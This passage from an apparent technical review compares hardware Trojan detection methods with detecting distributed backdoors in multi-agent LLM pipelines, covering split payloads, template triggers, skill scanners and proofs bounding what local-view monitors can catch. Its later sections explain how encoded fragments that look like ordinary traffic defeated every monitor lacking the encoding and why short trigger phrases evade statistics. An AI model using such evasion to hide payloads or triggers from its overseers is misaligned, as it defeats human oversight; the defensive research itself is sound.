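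### Electromagnetic measurements in 2026

In January 2026, Tahghigh and Salmani's *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* used electromagnetic probes on AES circuits, without a golden reference, to study a Trojan that leaks key bits continuously. They analysed 500 measurements with the Trojan and 500 without, using time windows of different lengths, and counted the statistical groups each analysis produced. The number of groups changed markedly with window length in the clean circuit but stayed lower and steadier in the infected one, at about three over much of the range.

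The difference is easy to see when both circuits are available, but a tester without a clean one would need to know what degree of steadiness indicates a Trojan. The paper gives no fixed threshold or error rates. An always-on Trojan also has no trigger, so the result provides little evidence about detecting distributed triggers.

Tahghigh and Salmani (February 2026) studied four Trojans with triggers in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*. They converted each measurement into an image of its frequencies over time, extracted features with a neural network and grouped the results. The largest group counts as normal, and a second, clearly separate group may indicate a Trojan. For one Trojan, which activated partway through 1,000 inputs and stayed active, the measurements formed two groups, centred near 0.06 and 0.8 on the paper's scale.

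This version of side-channel analysis loses the method's main advantage because the tester still has to supply the input that triggers the Trojan. The measurements separate because the Trojan activates during recording. The decision rule also requires anomalous behaviour in at least 20% of the measurements, but triggered Trojans may appear in as few as 2–5%, according to the paper. One of the four Trojans was active in 106 of 1,000 encryption rounds. If the anomaly score equalled the share of rounds in which the Trojan was active, it would be about 11%, too low for the rule to flag the chip.

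### Message statistics in place of current

A monitor could learn what is normal for measurable properties of an agent pipeline's runs, such as message length, mix of characters and number of steps, and flag departures. These measurements would take the place of supply current, which a client cannot measure in a pipeline. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues tested this approach in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

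Their backdoor was a split payload, like the one Zhu and colleagues introduced. A manager agent divided each task among three other agents, which queried either a company database or services for weather, news and geography. In the attacked runs, some tools returned a correct answer with an encrypted fragment attached. After each run, a program outside the agents tried to join the fragments. The monitor could read every agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs, but not that program.

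The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five open models in the two tool environments. No fragment appeared in 1,101 runs. In the 981 runs with fragments, the attack failed 553 times and succeeded 428 times. The success rate in these 981 runs ranged from 14.5% to 72.1%, depending on the model.

Their best-known result comes from a classifier that was trained on partial runs and read each run as it unfolded. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run. Runs averaged 14 steps, so the alarm usually came almost as soon as the first fragment appeared, and almost never before it.

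This warning is useful because the payload is not assembled until the agents have finished, so an operator who controls what happens next can stop the run in time. The warning might come too late if an attack assembled its payload during the run, or if nobody could interrupt the run.

### Two false positive rates

The classifier flagged about 1% of the runs without fragments, but 27.6% of all the runs that the researchers labelled safe. The second rate is much higher because they labelled a run unsafe only if the attack succeeded, so the 553 failed attacks counted as safe. Together, the two rates imply the classifier flagged about 80% of those failed attacks.

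Most operators would want to know that a tool had planted part of a malicious program, even if the program never ran, so 1% is the more meaningful figure for them. At that rate, a system with 10,000 harmless runs a day would still produce about 100 false alarms daily. The 27.6% figure matters to an operator who wants to interrupt only the attacks that would have succeeded.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues also trained a classifier on complete runs, which gave later warnings but fewer alarms. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 99.1% of successful attacks and 10.5% of all safe runs, with a median of five steps left. At a stricter setting, it flagged 86.0% of successful attacks and 2.5% of all safe runs, with a median of three steps left.

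### What the detector had learned

A classifier given only the latest tool output did about as well as one given the whole run so far. When they could use the length of the output, both caught more than 99% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of about 1% on runs without fragments. The detector was therefore detecting one conspicuous fragment, which is much easier than recognising a pattern spread across several agents.

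The study's closest counterpart to IC fingerprinting performed badly. It consisted of three anomaly detectors trained only on clean runs, much as a fingerprint comes only from genuine chips. None reached an AUROC of 0.7 on the combined data, and all were at or below chance when the researchers moved them from one tool environment to the other. One reason, as in the toy example, is that the detectors averaged features over the whole run. This diluted a signal present in only one or two steps, just as measuring the current of a whole chip hides a Trojan in one region. Fernandez Arias and colleagues add that a model trained without examples of attacks cannot identify which deviations matter.

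Even the classifiers trained on attacks depended heavily on the environment. One trained on the weather, news and geography tools had an F1 of 0.000 on the database, so it caught essentially no successful attacks there. Training on the database and testing on those tools gave an F1 of 0.647. On new tasks in familiar environments, the F1 was 0.891.

The AUROC on the database was still 0.864, so attacks generally received higher scores than safe runs. The threshold was in the wrong place because ordinary database output looks different from ordinary weather data. A few labelled runs from the new environment might be enough to set a better threshold, though an operator would need examples of attacks as well as clean runs to check it. A small language model trained on the full text of the runs did better under the same change, with an F1 of 0.531.

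Ready-made safety monitors could not replace the successful classifiers. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs. One general-purpose language model classified almost all runs as safe, and another classified most as unsafe. The agents behaved normally at every step, so the monitors had no misbehaviour to recognise. The successful classifiers relied on surface cues instead, and when the researchers reduced those cues, warnings came later and detection transferred less well between environments.

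### Why a short trigger may leave no trace

A split payload has to contain an entire program, in this case encrypted. Encrypted text looks random and makes a tool's output noticeably longer. By contrast, the user's half of Arif and colleagues' split trigger is only a harmless-looking piece of text.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that requests average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80. A four-word key lengthens the request by 0.05 standard deviations, the same shift as the Trojan caused in the whole chip. If the monitor examines segments of about 20 words with a standard deviation of 8, the shift is 0.5 standard deviations. Examining even shorter segments doesn't help much, because the key consists of ordinary words that an honest user could have written.

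An added gate leaks current whatever its purpose, so a sufficiently precise measurement could in principle reveal it. The main difference with text is that it has no corresponding physical effect that separates malicious words from harmless ones. The classifiers in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' study worked because that particular attack was bulky, and their results don't show that message statistics would reveal a short phrase.

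The other half of the trigger is in the template, so it is present on every run and makes the model process a little more text. But this happens on the remote agent's server, and the client receives only the reply. Even if the agent's owner reported how much text the model had processed, the client wouldn't know how long the template would be without the trigger.

A client could compare an agent with its own past behaviour by sending it the same set of requests every week. Repeating each request many times would average out the randomness in a language model's answers, as repeated readings average out measurement noise. A lasting change might then be a sign that someone had altered the template, but it might equally come from an honest update. An agent that was compromised from the start would show no change. Comparing different companies' agents has a similar difficulty, because honest agents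 differ from one another and repeating the requests doesn't remove those differences.

### Signals inside the model and between agents

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Fernandez Arias and colleagues list activation inspection among existing backdoor defences, and note that such defences judge one item in isolation. This is a weakness against a split payload, since each agent handles only a fragment. It may matter less against a split trigger. The compromised agent's model reads the key and the template together, so its activations reflect the complete condition even if neither text looks suspicious.

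This signal is the closest in an agent pipeline to a measurement from inside a chip. But only whoever runs the model can record it, and in Arif and colleagues' scenario that is the owner of the compromised agent. The client therefore could not use it, though an honest owner could if someone else had altered the owner's template.

The client can record which agent sends what to whom, and this message graph might reveal a change in routing. In one setting of Arif and colleagues' simulation, the key appears to raise a request's chance of reaching the compromised agent from about 30% to 70%.

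Such a skew is hard to interpret without knowing which phrase to look for. By chance, a harmless phrase that occurs in ten requests would go to the same agent at least seven times about 1% of the time. Among 10,000 such phrases, about 100 would look at least as suspicious as the key. If the routing didn't depend on the key, there would be no skew, and the message graph would look normal because the segment went to an agent that was supposed to receive it.

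### Whether side-channel analysis carries over

Side-channel analysis does not transfer to split triggers in ordinary language. On a chip, it works because every added gate and tapped wire has a physical effect, even while the Trojan is dormant. A short phrase in a request has no comparable effect, and any extra computation that the template causes happens where the client cannot measure it. An agent's owner could recover part of the method by monitoring activations, but would be observing the complete trigger rather than a dormant part.

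The statistical approach carries over to split payloads in altered form, measuring the length and character of messages instead of current and delay. In the one attack that Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested, it gave operators enough time to stop almost every successful run. But it needed labelled attacks for training and a threshold set for each environment, whereas IC fingerprinting needs only genuine chips.

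## Reviewing the design without running it

A buyer who has the netlist can search it for a Trojan's gates. The netlist includes them even if the Trojan never activates, so the buyer needs neither the input that triggers it nor a sensitive measurement. It is hard, though, to tell a dozen malicious gates from thousands of ordinary ones. Most methods exploit the fact that some of a trigger's wires rarely affect the output, since the trigger must leave the output unchanged in normal use. VeriTrust and HaTCh, both described below, also use records from ordinary tests, but neither needs those tests to activate the Trojan.

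### FANCI and control value

Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan introduced FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification) in 2013. It measures how much each wire influences the wires that depend on it. The measure is the control value:

control value = (input combinations in which flipping one input changes the wire) / (all input combinations)

An AND gate with eight inputs has 256 input combinations. Flipping the first input changes the output only when the other seven are all 1. This happens in two combinations, since the first input can be 0 or 1, so its control value is 2/256, or 1/128. By symmetry, the other seven inputs have the same control value. In an eight-input XOR gate, every flip changes the output, so each input has a control value of 1.

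A wider trigger has lower control values. For a 16-input AND gate, they fall to 1/32,768. Each extra wire also makes the full condition harder to reach in logic testing, so an attacker who widens a trigger to hide it from tests makes it easier for FANCI to detect.

*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes the rest of the procedure. For every wire in the design, FANCI estimates the control value of each input to the logic that feeds it, then combines these values into a score, such as their mean. A second score, triviality, measures how often the wire has the same value. A truth table for 40 inputs would have about a trillion rows, so FANCI evaluates only a fixed number of them. This sample can't distinguish a control value of one in a trillion from zero, but a reviewer would want to inspect the wire in either case.

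FANCI flags logic whose inputs rarely affect its output, whether or not it is malicious. A harmless circuit that compares a 32-bit address with one fixed value also has tiny control values, so an engineer has to examine each flagged wire and decide what it is for.

### Outside teams test FANCI

Benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a tool works against an attacker who understands it. For the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, research groups designed circuits with hidden backdoors and tried to get them past FANCI. They could invent new designs instead of modifying known ones, and some of the designs came without source code or a specification. The defenders had about three days for all the submissions and spent roughly an hour per design on manual analysis.

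FANCI detected every stealthy backdoor it was tested on. One was triggered by a 66-bit code, and the logic that checked for it was equivalent to a 66-input AND gate, which stood out immediately. Another received its code one bit at a time, like the sequential triggers described earlier, and FANCI flagged that logic too. Some detections needed much more manual work than others, and fully analysing a few large designs would have taken more than three days.

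FANCI missed most of the frequently active backdoors, because a backdoor that often changes the output has ordinary control values. Waksman and colleagues conclude that buyers should combine FANCI with functional testing, which is good at finding frequent misbehaviour. That is sensible, though testers would still have to observe the right output. The defenders in this exercise had built FANCI themselves, so an ordinary buyer might take longer to interpret its results.

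### VeriTrust and unused inputs

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) starts from the tests that designers already run and looks for inputs that normal behaviour doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues reason that a Trojan that leaves normal behaviour intact needs at least one such input.

In their example, a circuit should compute *d*₁ AND *d*₂. The Trojan adds two trigger inputs, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and changes the output when both are 1. The four inputs have 16 combinations, and the Trojan is active in four of them. Suppose the tests cover the other 12. VeriTrust then works as follows:

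1. It records which combinations occurred during the tests.
2. It treats the output for the four missing combinations as unknown.
3. It checks whether a function with fewer inputs fits everything the tests recorded. Here *d*₁ AND *d*₂ fits all 12 combinations.
4. It flags *t*₁ and *t*₂, because no recorded output depends on them.

Both trigger inputs may have been 1 many times during the tests, but never at the same time. A check for wires that never change would not flag them, but VeriTrust does. It is therefore well suited to triggers that combine individually common values, which test generators aimed at rare nets can miss.

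Recording every combination would take too much memory for a large circuit, so VeriTrust groups combinations into logical terms and stops tracking a term once a test has activated it. It checks only the chip's outputs and the inputs to its flip-flops, because a Trojan that affects a wire also affects everything downstream.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the full check never misses a dedicated trigger input, provided the tests would catch any Trojan they activate. It can still flag legitimate inputs if the tests don't exercise some normal functions. The proof doesn't cover Trojans that replace part of the normal function, but the researchers expect ordinary testing to find those.

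VeriTrust flagged all 33 Trojans inserted in an open-source system-on-chip, 24 in source code and nine in netlists, using the 17 test programs supplied with that design. An earlier method, which looks for pairs of wires that stay equal throughout the tests, missed four of the nine netlist Trojans. VeriTrust made the tests take about 35% longer.

Work published in 2014 found triggers that neither FANCI nor VeriTrust flagged. It also proposed extended versions of both tools that can find these triggers by examining several stages of a circuit together. The extended versions need much more computation. According to *HaTCh* (van Dijk, Haider and colleagues, 2017), the amount grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the Trojan.

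### HaTCh and its guarantee

Those failures raise the question of whether a detector can be guaranteed to catch Trojans that nobody has built yet. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2014) argue in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* that detecting a small set of known Trojans is too weak a standard. They designed HaTCh to detect, with near certainty, every Trojan in a precisely defined class whose size grows exponentially with the number of wires in the core.

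HaTCh's learning phase begins with a blacklist of every combination of values on up to *d* wires, where *d* is the trigger dimension defined earlier. A simulator works out the correct outputs while an emulator runs the core. If the two disagree, the buyer rejects the core. Otherwise, HaTCh removes from the blacklist every combination that occurred, and it continues until further tests no longer shorten the list. The tagging phase then adds circuitry that raises an alarm if any remaining combination occurs in use, so HaTCh can protect a chip whose Trojan never activated in a test.

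A Trojan could activate during learning and happen to produce the correct output. HaTCh would then wrongly remove its trigger from the blacklist. For one learning run, the chance of this is at most *α*, the implicit behaviour factor. HaTCh therefore makes *k* independent blacklists and keeps any combination that remains on at least one of them, so that

P(the Trojan escapes) ≤ *α*^*k*

If *α* is 0.5, 20 blacklists bring the risk below one in a million. Some Trust-Hub Trojans have an *α* of about 0.99, which raises the number of blacklists needed for the same guarantee to about 1,400.

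HaTCh caught all the Trust-Hub Trojans that van Dijk and colleagues tested, as well as the 2014 triggers, but the blacklists varied greatly in length. In one benchmark circuit, the list shrank from 5,860 wires to one after 100 test patterns. In another, it fell from 5,474 to 1,215 and stayed there through 200,000 patterns. The extra circuitry for that chip would have to monitor all 1,215 wires, most of which presumably belong to harmless logic that the tests seldom use.

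### What the guarantee costs

The bound on HaTCh's running time grows in proportion to (2*n*²)^*d* for a circuit with *n* wires. With 10,000 wires, raising *d* by one multiplies the bound by 200 million. All the Trust-Hub Trojans in the class have *d* = 1, so the benchmarks never test HaTCh at the values of *d* where it becomes slow.

Van Dijk and colleagues compare HaTCh with the extended version of VeriTrust, for triggers built as a tree of two-input gates. In their comparison, *d* rises by one each time the number of trigger inputs doubles. Their formulas, which leave out constant factors, give about 65,000 steps for extended VeriTrust on a 16-input trigger and 3 × 10¹⁶ for HaTCh. For 256 inputs, they give about 10⁷⁷ steps for extended VeriTrust and 3 × 10⁵¹ for HaTCh. HaTCh's step count grows more slowly, but it becomes the smaller of the two only for triggers so large that neither computation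 could finish.

The buyer also has to choose *d* before starting, and HaTCh's guarantee doesn't cover Trojans with a larger *d*. The proof assumes that the test inputs closely resemble the inputs the chip will receive in use.

### What the dispute over HaTCh settled

Bhardwaj and Roy said that their key-leaking Trojan defeated HaTCh. Haider and colleagues replied in 2018 that it was outside the class of Trojans HaTCh covers, but their reason changed. They first said that the Trojan was always on and so had no trigger. Bhardwaj and Roy answered that it did have one, because it leaked the key only while the encryption circuit was idle. Haider and colleagues accepted that the trigger could be described that way, but argued instead that the core's specification allowed random output, so no test could recognise a wrong value.

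The second reason is sound, and the exchange exposes no error in HaTCh's proof. But HaTCh offers no guarantee for the part of a chip that has to produce random-looking output, so the proof gives little reassurance to a buyer who needs such a chip. Haider and colleagues recommend testing the predictable part separately. They also state that how an attacker triggers a Trojan doesn't matter, as long as some condition inside the core appears only when the Trojan activates. Even a Trojan that responds to a sensor would then be in the class.

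### Reviewers that learn from netlists

Most recent tools for reviewing netlists use machine learning. A graph neural network treats gates as points and wires as links, and classifies each gate from its own features and those of its neighbours. Muralidhar and colleagues, who built an early version, had very few benchmarks to train it on. Only five of the 96 Trust-Hub circuits had triggers that ordinary user input could activate, so they generated their own.

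The newest results are nearly perfect on paper but need caution. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman, 2026) reports 99.06% precision (the share of flagged gates that are malicious) and 99.59% recall (the share of malicious gates flagged) on 21 Trust-Hub circuits. Several of its detection rates contradict the counts beside them. For example, one circuit has a listed rate of 78% although all nine of its malicious gates were found. The results also cover every gate in all 21 circuits, although the researchers set aside only 15% of their data for testing, so some of the score appears to come from circuits in the training data.

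Machine-learning detectors can also do much worse against Trojans designed to evade them. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) cites work in which adapted Trojans evaded graph-based classifiers 83% of the time.

A contest at the 2025 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design gave a fairer test because the organisers kept 60 netlists hidden. Forty contained one of ten known types of Trojan and 20 were clean. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) compared hand-written rules with the five best teams and with a small BERT-type language model trained on the contest's public netlists.

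| Reviewer | Mean F1 for locating Trojan gates | Clean netlists classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.957 | 95% |
| Top five teams | 0.886 | 70% |
| BERT model | 0.254 | not tested |

The rules processed all 60 netlists in under a minute. The BERT model found 83% of the malicious gates, but only about 20% of the gates it flagged were malicious. It was trained on just 30 netlists and had about 25 million parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models. The rules had an advantage because the researchers wrote them for the contest's ten Trojan types, whose source code was public. The results show that a known Trojan remains recognisable after a synthesis tool has rearranged its gates, but an unfamiliar Trojan could easily match none of the rules.

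The false positives are the more worrying result. The top teams wrongly flagged 30% of the clean netlists, and every team and the hand-written rules flagged the same clean design.

Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, describe a method that needs no examples of Trojans. They convert a netlist into two-input AND gates and inversions, train a model to predict which connections are typical of that design, and rank the gates with unusual connections highest for manual review. They ran the method on netlists of up to 9.87 million nodes, but say modern systems-on-chip have hundreds of millions of gates or more. Reviewing the top 1% of 9.87 million nodes would already mean checking almost 100,000. The researchers also assume that a trigger's connections are structurally rare, which they consider very hard for an attacker to avoid.

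### Language models that read source code

A buyer who receives source code can give it directly to a language model. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this. They had GPT-4.1 insert Trojans into about 4,000 clean designs, producing more than 17,000 infected versions. They also removed comments and variable names that would have given the Trojans away.

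Given only a prompt, GPT-4o classified 94% of the test designs correctly. TrojanLoC classified up to 99% correctly. It used a language model trained on hardware code to turn each design into a list of numbers, which a separate classifier then labelled. Two graph networks scored 80% and 27%. But about 80% of the designs in the dataset contained a Trojan, so flagging every design would also have scored about 80%.

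This mix also makes false alarms look rarer than they are. GPT-4o and the best version of TrojanLoC both had a precision of about 99%. At these proportions, that means they flagged roughly 4% of clean designs. If one design in 1,000 were infected, each would produce about 40 false alarms for every real Trojan.

TrojanLoC can also flag individual lines, with an F1 of up to 0.89 for malicious ones. The true Trojan lines consistently ranked in its top 3–5%, so a human reviewer would have much less to read. But GPT-4.1 generated all the Trojans, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognize that model's coding style. Each design was also a single module, so the results don't cover a Trojan divided between IP cores.

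### What a reviewer can read in an agent pipeline

Some parts of an agent pipeline are as readable as a netlist. A client can inspect the code of the tools it runs, each component's manifest, and the permissions each component requests. It can also read its own templates and any that other companies disclose. If it controls the router, it can draw a routing graph showing which agents could receive each type of segment.

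A reviewer cannot inspect a remote agent's hidden template or the weights of a model on someone else's server. An open model's weights are available, but they are billions of numbers with no individual meaning, so nobody can work out what they do by reading them. A reviewer can work out what a group of gates in a netlist does because each gate has a known function.

Checking for unused permissions may be the closest match for VeriTrust. Suppose a weather tool's manifest includes permission to send email, but the tool never uses it in any test. The permission is either unnecessary or reserved for something the tests didn't cover, and a reviewer has good reason to ask which. This check works because the manifest contains a short, exact list of permissions. It wouldn't expose a backdoor that used only permissions the tool needs for its normal work.

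### How accurate skill scanners are

Most evidence about reviewing agent components concerns skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
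| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 85% | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| YARA | 73 of 80 (91%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 80 (33%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |

None of these tools seems reliable enough to use alone. OSS-Detect-Backdoor was barely better than chance, and it raised more alerts per harmless skill than per malicious one. Adding a language model to the Cisco scanner increased both of its error rates.

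*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found the same trade-off. Scanners with few false alarms could miss most malicious skills, while more sensitive ones flagged many harmless skills. In *SkillAudit* (2026), a scanner designed for high recall found 90.9% of 186 risks that experts had planted in 29 skills, including 97% of the most severe. It also over-reported minor risks.

The Cisco scanner's precision on the 140 test skills was as high as 69% because more than half of them were malicious. In a registry of 10,000 skills where 1% are malicious, a scanner with the same error rates would catch 91 of the 100 malicious skills and flag about 5,400 harmless ones, giving a precision of about 1.6%.

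*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports a similar figure from real registries, where a scanner based on text patterns had a precision of at most 1.1%. One of its rules treated a standard Python function for text searches as a sign of code injection because its name contained "compile". The scanner also treated documentation and test files like working code.

The study's own pipeline, which also runs suspicious skills and observes what they do, reached 99.6%. That comparison may make the pipeline look better than it is, because the malicious skills in the study's labelled dataset had already been confirmed by running them, and the harmless ones came only from skills that static analysis hadn't flagged.

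Combining scanners helps less than one might expect because they disagree so much. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. All five flagged only 33, while exactly two agreed on 1,629. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. In a sample audited by hand for that study, static analysis had caught only about 22% of the cases that deserved a flag, and the most sensitive scanner had caught 61%. About 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged also deserved one.

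These recall figures cover malicious or risky skills in general, so they don't measure how often a scanner would flag a template line that is harmless until a particular request arrives.

### Why text has no truth table

FANCI's calculation needs a finite list of inputs with two values each and one definite output for every combination. An eight-input gate has 256 combinations, while a 1,000-token request from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. FANCI already samples large tables, so size alone doesn't rule it out. The more serious problem is that agents don't meet the other requirements either.

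A reviewer can flip a wire from 0 to 1, but there is no single equivalent change for a phrase. The reviewer could delete, replace or paraphrase it, and each choice might give a different control value. An agent's answer can also vary when the input stays the same, so a change in the answer may have nothing to do with the phrase.

A reviewer with a disclosed template could still estimate how much each sentence matters by deleting it and comparing the agent's actions over many requests. But this means running the agent, so it is closer to testing than to reading the design. Unlike an exact control value, the estimate would also depend on which requests the reviewer chose.

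Low influence is also much weaker evidence of a backdoor in text than in a circuit. A sentence in a travel agent's template about what to do when an airline goes bankrupt might be sensible yet affect only one request in 10,000, far below the 1/128 of the eight-input AND gate. Good instructions contain many rare exceptions, so a text version of FANCI would flag many legitimate lines along with any malicious ones.

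HaTCh's blacklist has a similar problem. A blacklist of untested word combinations would flag almost every message, because almost every message contains one. A blacklist of untested combinations of agent, tool and permission would be manageable, but it couldn't detect a trigger phrase that led to an ordinary tool call.

### Whether design review carries over

Design review *transfers in altered form* to the parts of an agent pipeline that a client can read. Tool code, permissions and routing rules are exact enough to check much as an engineer checks a netlist. Written instructions can't be checked by calculation, so people or trained models have to judge them. This judgement is still unreliable, as the skill scanners show, so a flag is a reason to look more closely and a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

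FANCI's exact control value and HaTCh's guarantee do not transfer to language-model triggers, because text inputs are not two-valued and the agent's output isn't fully predictable. A client also cannot review the half of Arif and colleagues' trigger that is in a remote agent's hidden template.

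## What inspection of single parts cannot reveal

A client who cannot read a remote agent's template can still monitor the messages it sends and receives. Most such monitors have a local view, meaning they inspect one message, step or component at a time. A monitor with an assembled view inspects the parts after they are combined. In July 2026, Hu and Wang proved a limit on what any detector with a local view can achieve, and tested it on backdoors that divide a payload between agents. The limit depends on how much the attacker's fragments differ from harmless messages in the monitor's view, so a more powerful detector with the same view cannot exceed it.

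### Total variation distance and the bound

Suppose a monitor records only whether each message is short, medium or long. Of the harmless messages, 50% are short, 30% medium and 20% long. Of the attack fragments, 45% are short, 30% medium and 25% long. The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest difference in probability for any outcome or set of outcomes. Here it is 0.05, because 25% of attack fragments are long, compared with 20% of harmless messages, and no other difference is larger. A distance of 0 means the groups look identical to the monitor, and 1 means they never overlap.

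The distance depends on what the monitor observes. A monitor that also read the words might find a larger distance, but never a smaller one, because it could ignore the words.

Hu and Wang's bound is

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ *D*

The true positive rate is the share of attack fragments that the detector flags, and *D* is the distance between harmless and attack fragments in the monitored view. The proof is short. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the detector flags a fragment with appearance *x*, and let *A*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) be the shares of attack and harmless fragments with that appearance. Then

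true positive rate − false positive rate = the sum over all *x* of *f*(*x*) × (*A*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))

Some terms are negative because the appearance is more common among harmless fragments. Dropping them cannot lower the total. In the remaining terms, *f*(*x*) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the total either. This leaves the sum of *A*(*x*) − *H*(*x*) over every appearance that is more common in attacks, which equals *D*. The original total is therefore at most *D*, however the detector works.

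With a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 5%, a detector therefore catches at most 10% of fragments. The real figure may be lower. In the message-length example, the best detector at that false positive rate flags a quarter of the long messages and catches 6.25% of the fragments.

The mathematics is much older than agent systems. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, derives the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, which gives the smallest possible sum of the two error rates (missed attacks and false alarms) as 1 − *D*. Hu and Wang's contribution is to apply it to what an agent monitor can observe.

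The bound also limits AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + *D* − ½*D*²

When the total variation distance between two distributions is 0.05, no detector can distinguish them with an AUROC above about 0.55. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used the formula behind this limit to argue that AI-written text becomes harder to detect as it becomes more like human writing.

A high AUROC proves that the distance between the two distributions is large, but an AUROC near 0.5 may only mean that the detector is poor. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the best possible detector compares how likely each text is under the two distributions. This requires knowing both distributions, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor knows at most the harmless one.

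### Why checking every fragment separately doesn't help much

A natural response is to check all the fragments and raise an alarm if any one of them looks suspicious. Hu and Wang show that this gains little. For *K* fragments, each at a distance of at most *D* from harmless messages, and a false positive rate of *α* per fragment,

chance of catching the attack ≤ *K* × (*α* + *D*)

With four fragments, *α* = 5% and *D* = 0.05, the limit is 40% rather than 10%, but much of the apparent gain comes from accepting more false alarms. A harmless run also has four chances to set off the alarm, so if false alarms are independent, 18.5% of harmless runs will cause at least one (1 − 0.95⁴).

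This second bound covers only monitors that judge each fragment alone and then combine the verdicts. A monitor that scores the fragments together can do much better.

### Two coins

Two fair coins land independently in the harmless case and always match in the attack case. The table gives the probability of each result.

| Case | Both heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
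| Harmless | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Attack | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who watches only one coin sees heads half the time in both cases, so the distance between the cases is 0 and more observations won't help. For someone who sees both coins together, the distance is 0.5. A detector that flags every matching pair catches every attack, but has a false positive rate of 50%.

That rate is too high to be useful, but repetition lowers it quickly. If the observer sees ten pairs and raises an alarm only when all ten match, the detector still catches every attack, and the false positive rate drops to 1 in 1,024. An observer who sees only one coin from each pair still learns nothing about whether there is an attack, even after ten throws.

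Examining parts together can also help by adding up weak evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that when two sources differ even slightly, the distance between samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the samples grow. The samples have to be independent and come from the same source, which is a strong assumption for messages in one conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, pooled weak warning signs across user accounts and caught distributed misuse about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, although the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

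When a payload is split, the benefit of examining the fragments together depends on how conspicuous each one is. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, reading the whole run gave a classifier an advantage only when the researchers withheld the length of the tool outputs.

### What happened when the fragments looked ordinary

Hu and Wang tested the same general kind of attack, in which a program outside the agents joins the fragments of a malicious program. One set of tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs 97 ordinary user tasks with malicious instructions hidden in tool results (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). A detector that ships with AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the attack only split the payload. By the formula above, those fragments were at a distance of at least 0.40 from harmless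 messages, so splitting alone left plenty of evidence of the attack.

Once the fragments looked like ordinary traffic, the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.50. The detector gave the fragments an average score of 0.046 and harmless messages an average of 0.049.

The researchers then gave monitors every fragment of a three-part payload. They set each monitor's threshold to allow about 5% false positives and counted how many of 50 attacks it blocked.

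| What the monitor had | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Every fragment, undecoded | 0 of 50 |
| Every fragment and a set of standard decoders | 0 of 50 |
| Every fragment and a language model's guesses at the hidden content | 6 of 50 |
| The full run, read by a ready-made neural detector | 10 of 50 |
| Every fragment and the encoding family | 50 of 50 |

The last monitor was given the family of encodings the attacker had used, so it could recover the program and recognise it before it ran. It stopped every attack on all four open models in the main tests. Without a defence, 58% to 100% of the attacks on those models succeeded. Blocking 50 out of 50 attacks is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

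A defender would not normally have that knowledge, so Hu and Wang treat the successful monitor as evidence of what is possible with the right information, not as a defence ready for use. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because the harmless runs in this test contained no code. Those runs scored at most 0.12 and the attacks scored 1.24, so almost any threshold in between would have worked. Harmless programming tasks scored 0.90 on average. The monitor could still separate these from attacks perfectly, but only with a much higher threshold than the first test required.

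### Seeing every part and being able to read it

The monitor that blocked none of the attacks received all the fragments, so the bound on single fragments doesn't explain its failure. Together, the fragments contained the whole program, but in a form the monitor could not interpret.

Standard information theory doesn't distinguish between these situations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's intercepted, encrypted messages, which in the classical sense contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. The paper proposes a measure that accounts for the reader's abilities. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) applies the idea to monitoring language models.

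The measure starts with a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader can actually carry out. The best of them has some average error when it predicts *Y* without the message, and a lower or equal error with it. The difference is the usable information:

usable information = (lowest error in *V* without the message) − (lowest error in *V* with the message)

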